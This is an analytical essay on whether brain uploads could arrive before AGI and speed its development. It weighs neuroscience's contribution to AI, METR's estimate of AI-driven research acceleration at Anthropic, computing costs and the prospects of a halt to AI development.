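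AI companies are better equipped than neuroscientists to turn these results into working systems. A project that stalls after solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem has helped to build AGI without producing an upload. The author expects AGI to wipe out humanity, so considers the research harmful. Readers who disagree about the danger can still accept the argument about timing.

The post argues that Cortese's blind replication would not avoid this problem, even though it produces no algorithm for others to take, because no project could stick to pure copying. It would have to build and test partial models along the way, and any tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex for someone else to train. Leaving out learning would not help either, since an emulation that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model. The author also doubts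 that a project this long and complex could keep its results secret.

Little historical evidence supports the argument. The author accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and thinks this is because so little of the brain can be emulated yet. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the large benefits to AI are a prediction about a stage no project has reached.

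Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, has a similar worry about learning rules but wants faster mapping of neural connections. He thinks the cortex runs a large-scale learning algorithm. A map of its wiring would mostly show what one brain had learned, much as a trained network's weights would, and would reveal the algorithm only indirectly. He believes the hypothalamus and brainstem produce drives such as the human social instincts. These regions contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Wiring maps would help a great deal in understanding those circuits, and that knowledge might help developers give an AI something like compassion.

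Byrnes also wants the maps because they would keep uploads possible. If complete human wiring maps existed before anyone understood how the cortex learns, an upload might come soon after brain-inspired AGI. He still expects the AGI to come first, because people who understand a part of the brain well enough to simulate it also understand it well enough to imitate it.

The two positions overlap, since the forum post gives some credence to Byrnes's view of mapping and both authors regard the learning rules as the dangerous part. If they are right, work on how synapses change is the stage of upload research most likely to hasten AGI, and scanning contributes much less. Foresight Institute, a non-profit that held a workshop on emulation in 2023, records the same worry about neuroscience helping AGI and reports that no consensus emerged.

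### A day sooner for $100 million

The estimate comes from an appendix to djbinder's memo and multiplies two fractions:

years saved = neuroscience's share of AI progress × ($100 million ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

The number of years until AGI doesn't affect the result, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to help but also makes $100 million a smaller share of the money spent in that time. The appendix labels its results as days per year of waiting, and a reader who took that label literally would overstate the effect tenfold for an AGI ten years away.

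To estimate the first fraction, the appendix sorts 20 advances in AI by how much they owe to neuroscience.

| Debt to neuroscience | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | Neural networks (1958), convolutional networks (1989) |
| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning (1988), attention (2014) |
| None | 13 | Backpropagation (1986), transformers (2017), learning from human feedback (2022) |

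"Weak" means there is a link, but engineers or mathematicians would plausibly have made the advance anyway. Djbinder puts neuroscience's share at a generous 20% over the whole period, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Comparing global spending on neuroscience and AI suggests 2% or less. Djbinder settles on an average of 3%, but considers zero the single most likely value.

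For the second fraction, the memo takes $100 million to be about 7% of a year's spending. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or 18 hours. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

Several of these inputs are weak. The table counts every advance equally, even though backpropagation and transformers are ways of building or training neural networks and would have had no use without the 1958 idea. Giving that idea more weight would raise neuroscience's historical share, but would help little in predicting where the next advance will come from. The spending comparison depends on companies already knowing where the best ideas are. Some investors evidently disagree with most of the industry, since, according to the forum post, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm.

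The memo also gives inconsistent figures for annual world spending on relevant neuroscience. Its calculation uses $1 billion to $2 billion, but other passages give $2 billion to $4 billion, or $0.5 billion. Across all these figures, with neuroscience's share held at 3%, the time saved ranges from about 7 hours to 2.2 days.

The weakest input is the chance that AI is missing one large insight. Current methods might stall in a way that only a discovery about the brain could fix. The memo assumes a 20% chance per decade of such a discovery and that it would save five years. That averages to one year saved per decade, or 10% of progress, but nothing supports the 20% or the five years. The table below uses other values, assuming that relevant neuroscience costs $1.5 billion a year and that each dollar is equally likely to produce the insight.

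| Chance per decade | Years saved | Average effect of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 3 hours |
| 20% | 5 | 2.4 days |
| 50% | 10 | 12 days |

Money spent on emulation might be more likely to find the insight than the same amount spent on average neuroscience, because an upload project would have to measure how synapses change. If it were ten times as likely, the middle row would rise to 24 days. But no discovery can save five years if AGI is only four years away.

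An average also hides how the risk is distributed. Most likely, $100 million would make no difference, but there is a very small chance it would make a difference of years. A forecaster should therefore include a small chance that the direct route is much shorter, rather than subtract a day from it.

The effect also depends on total spending, and an upload would cost more than $100 million. At the memo's central rate, a $30 billion project would bring AGI forward by seven or eight months. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that AI developers would learn as much from the last $100 million of spending as from the first.

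### Why this isn't evidence for the upload route

None of this help requires a finished upload. Kapitonova and Ball used other neuroscientists' public recordings, so they didn't need an emulation project either. If a robot trained on brain activity does well, that is progress on the direct route.

The break-even test can include the by-product. Suppose that by the time the upload arrives, brain research has contributed the equivalent of b years of AGI research. The upload project then brings AGI sooner if

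g(W − U) + b > fU

If b is larger than fU, this holds even when g is zero, meaning the upload itself does no useful work. Such a project would have hastened AGI, but its funders could have paid for the useful brain research without the upload.

The fairer comparison is with a direct route that has the same findings. If somebody else pays for the brain research, b shortens both routes, and the upload route wins only if

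g(W − U − b) > fU

In the earlier example, where W is 20, U is 10 and f is 0.2, the upload had to speed up research by more than 20%. That threshold rises to 25% if brain research shortens the direct route to AGI by two years, and to 40% if it shortens it by five. If it shortens the route by ten years, AGI arrives by the direct route in the same year as the upload, so there is no research left for the upload to speed up.

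## How fast AI is advancing without uploads

Cortese wanted an upload because it would be a researcher who could think fast and work in many copies. AI companies already use models for part of a researcher's work, and by November 2026 there was good evidence that these models were speeding up the development of their successors. This speedup shortens W, the time the direct route needs without uploads. A reasonable central estimate for W is five years from the end of 2026, though it could be much shorter or longer. An upload is about 22 years away even on Schons's optimistic date.

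### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal data for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, headcount, training compute and AI usage. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

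METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Way of measuring | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
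| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

In the main analysis, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

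The result depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models fit a lasting acceleration better.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's research now goes at twice the old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, it would go at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI therefore makes the research about 1.7 times as fast, a g of about 0.7 in the break-even test. That is slightly more than the 0.6 that seemed a fair guess for thousands of uploads in the late 2040s.

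The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research.

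Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

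The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. A forecaster would want these because W depends on whether the acceleration continues. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more information.

### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

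Anthropic's staff report far bigger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had reported half that with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Both figures could be right, because faster coding doesn't shorten the rest of a research project. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, one participant said they tested product ideas more quickly but found good ones about as often as before.

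People who model AI progress disagree about how much it would speed up if staff worked faster. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, and says the AI Futures Project's model implies roughly eight times. Anthropic's published reasoning implies about 40 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, as in models where researchers get in one another's way, the same gain in productivity would speed up progress by a different amount under each view.

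| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if staff are 4 times as productive | If 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

Every entry falls within the range METR considers plausible, so the polls do little to narrow its estimate. People are also poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

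### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in a single year. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

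On 10 November 2026, in papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that these statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

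Anthropic's August risk report put the observed acceleration below a factor of two, but METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was already close to two, at 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking those models had not.

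The November announcement is weaker evidence for estimating W than METR's measurement. Anthropic's staff know more about their next models than anyone else, but the filing doesn't name the models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

### Research with a score and research without one

An AI system can most easily do research on its own when a score measures its success, because it can try an idea, check the score and try again. On such problems, AI may already be able to do what Cortese wanted an upload to do.

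But METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as a research assistant, though METR saw some signs that AI will soon do more on its own. If people still have to choose the research questions, the pace of progress on benchmarks could double again without halving the time until AGI.

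### How many years are left

Nobody knows how much progress AGI still needs, but we can calculate how much would have to remain for an upload to arrive first. We measure the remaining work in years of progress at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, before the acceleration that METR found. The last column of the table assumes that research starts at twice that pace and that the pace then doubles every two years.

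| Work left, at the old pace | At 1.3 times the old pace | At twice the old pace | If the pace keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.8 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 years | 7.7 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 4.3 years |
| 40 years | 31 years | 20 years | 6.0 years |

If AI advances at twice the old pace, an upload in 2048 could come before AGI only if AGI is at least 44 years away at the old pace. If AI advances at 1.3 times the old pace, the bottom of METR's plausible range, the minimum is about 29 years.

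Published timelines are shorter than that. In April 2026, before METR's assessment, djbinder expected AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

Automated AI research isn't the same as AGI, and extending a steep curve for another year is a risky way to forecast. But others in METR's field have recently underestimated progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

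The central estimate of five years for W assumes that the remaining work would have taken ten years at the old pace and that progress doesn't accelerate further. A W of two years would require continued acceleration, and fifteen would require a serious obstacle. Values above 22 years are possible only if something goes badly wrong with current methods or people decide to stop AI development.

### What the same chips could do

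By djbinder's central estimate, running one upload would take 20,000 H100 chips. Each copy of a leading AI model needs only 8 to 16, so the same chips could run at least a thousand copies. A larger future model might need 100 chips per copy. In the table, every chip costs $2 an hour.

| Worker | How many 20,000 H100s could run | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Upload at human speed | 1 | $40,000 |
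| Upload at five times human speed | 1 | $8,000 |
| AI model on 100 chips | 200 | $200 |
| AI model on 16 chips | 1,250 | $32 |
| AI model on 8 chips | 2,500 | $16 |

The largest of these models costs as much as a senior knowledge worker.

The cost difference is even bigger for a single piece of work. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An upload that spent three hours of thought on the memo, at five times human speed, would cost $24,000, several hundred thousand times as much.

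The second comparison understates the AI's cost. A model doing research also reads files, runs programs and discards failed attempts, so the finished text is a small part of what the customer pays for. Even with a thousand times as many tokens, the memo would cost less than $100. The hourly comparison overstates the AI's cost, because one copy on 8 or 16 chips can usually answer many requests at once.

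A more serious problem is that an hour of an AI's work may not be worth an hour of a good researcher's. Even at Anthropic, people still direct the research. Suppose every AI copy needs constant supervision by a human expert. If the expert costs $200 an hour and the chips cost $32, the total is $232 an hour, and the upload still costs 34 times as much. The upload could supervise AI too, but to justify its cost, each hour of its supervision would have to be worth about 40 hours of a living expert's.

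These costs will change by the time anyone can make an upload. Djbinder expects AI to keep its advantage, because a developer can design a model for the job, whereas evolution had to build the brain out of cells. An upload would also have to reproduce everything the brain does, even though much of it, such as controlling the body, contributes little to abstract thought.

### AGI first, uploads afterwards

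If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, it will probably help make the first uploads. It could trace the neurons in a brain scan, plan experiments and write the emulation software, leaving mostly the physical work. That work would take at least several months after AGI arrives, and more likely over a year.

This reverses the order in Cortese's argument. He proposed copying a brain because nobody knew how to design a mind. Once AGI exists, somebody has designed a mind, and an upload has no AGI research left to speed up. In the break-even test, W − U becomes negative, so uploads can't break even at any value of g.

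AI will also help neuroscientists before it reaches AGI, which could make both dates earlier. But for an upload to arrive in five years instead of 22, emulation research would have to go more than four times as fast as Schons's optimistic schedule, and AI research would have to get no further help from AI in the meantime. The same models help AI research too, and it doesn't have to wait for tissue to be cut or cells to grow.

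Uploads might still be useful after AGI, either to oversee later machines or to study as working examples of human values. Djbinder doubts both uses, because living people can oversee machines with the help of AI tools, and researchers can interview and observe living people without destroying a brain. An upload could also contribute to an intelligence explosion that AGI had started, but it would be slow and expensive compared with the machines already improving one another.

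### If AI development stopped

Uploads could come first if governments or companies held AI back for long enough. If W is five years and U is 22, AI progress would have to run at less than a quarter of its present pace for those 22 years, while emulation research continued at full speed.

The delays AI leaders proposed in late 2026 are much shorter. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Closing a 17-year gap would take about 70 waits of 90 days, even if nobody did useful AI research during them. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay.

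Companies have strong reasons not to stop alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI, and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The same problem arises between countries. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports Anthropic's estimate that the main Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind it. If those developers kept working while American companies stopped, they could close that gap long before anyone finished an upload.

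A global halt would also have to last. If it had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving for 22 years would be about one in ten. With a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving that long would be about one in three.

The wait would be much shorter if the halt began when AI was already near human level and people could use that AI to make uploads. This is the case djbinder considers most favourable to investing in emulation, with uploads taking about a year to build. But djbinder sees only a 1% chance that the world agrees to such a halt and that uploads then prove useful for safety.

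Spending money on emulation beforehand would rarely decide the outcome. If a halt is stable, the uploads will arrive anyway, and if it is very unstable, it will collapse before they are ready. Early spending matters only if the halt would have failed in the short period that the spending saves. Let h be the chance of collapse per month, T the building time in months and Δ the number of months saved. The chance that the halt fails in that period is roughly

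h × Δ × e^(−hT)

which is highest when h = 1/T. Djbinder estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months. With T at 12 months, the best possible result is 0.9%, and djbinder considers 0.3% more realistic.

A halt also creates a problem for Cortese's plan in particular. If the law forbids people from building AGI, it presumably forbids uploads from building it too. Suppose AGI needs five more years of research and a halt starting now lasts 25 years, so W is 30 years. An upload that arrives in year 22 can't work on AGI until the halt ends three years later, so it can save less than five years. A halt that worked by limiting large computers might also stop an upload from running, since an upload needs as many chips as a large AI project.

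So a long halt could let uploads arrive before AGI without making them a faster route to it. Such a halt suits Salamon's plan better, because she wanted the uploads to work on safety.

### Where an upload might still be needed

Djbinder allows that an upload could be valuable where someone needs a specific person's identity, values or way of thinking, which an AI system could not provide just by being cheap. AGI research could include such work if one exceptional scientist saw what everyone else had missed. Copying that person would then be very valuable.

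Uploading the scientist seems unlikely to bring AGI forward, though. The scientist can start now, and by the time an upload was ready in 2048, they would have had 22 years to work on the problem with increasingly capable AI assistants. The upload would be useful mainly if the work needed many lifetimes of that person's thought, or if they died first and left a well-preserved brain.

A better reason to keep the upload route open is that current AI methods may meet a barrier they can't pass. AI might remain unable to make the most important contributions to model training by itself, so research would still depend on human judgement even as benchmark scores improved. According to Bot Mutiny, METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation and that the link between scores and wider ability is uncertain.

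Suppose such a barrier raised W to 40 years, and the upload still arrived in year 22 without taking effort away from AI research. With g at 0.6, the upload would bring AGI forward by nearly seven years. The true gain might be larger, because AI would already be doing the routine work cheaply and uploads would supply the judgement that research lacked.

But people would learn a lot about brains while making the upload. If their findings shortened the direct route by ten years, the upload itself would save only three more. If the findings shortened it by 18 years, the direct route would reach AGI as soon as the upload was finished. The upload would make a large difference only if people could get past the barrier by copying a brain but not by learning how it works.
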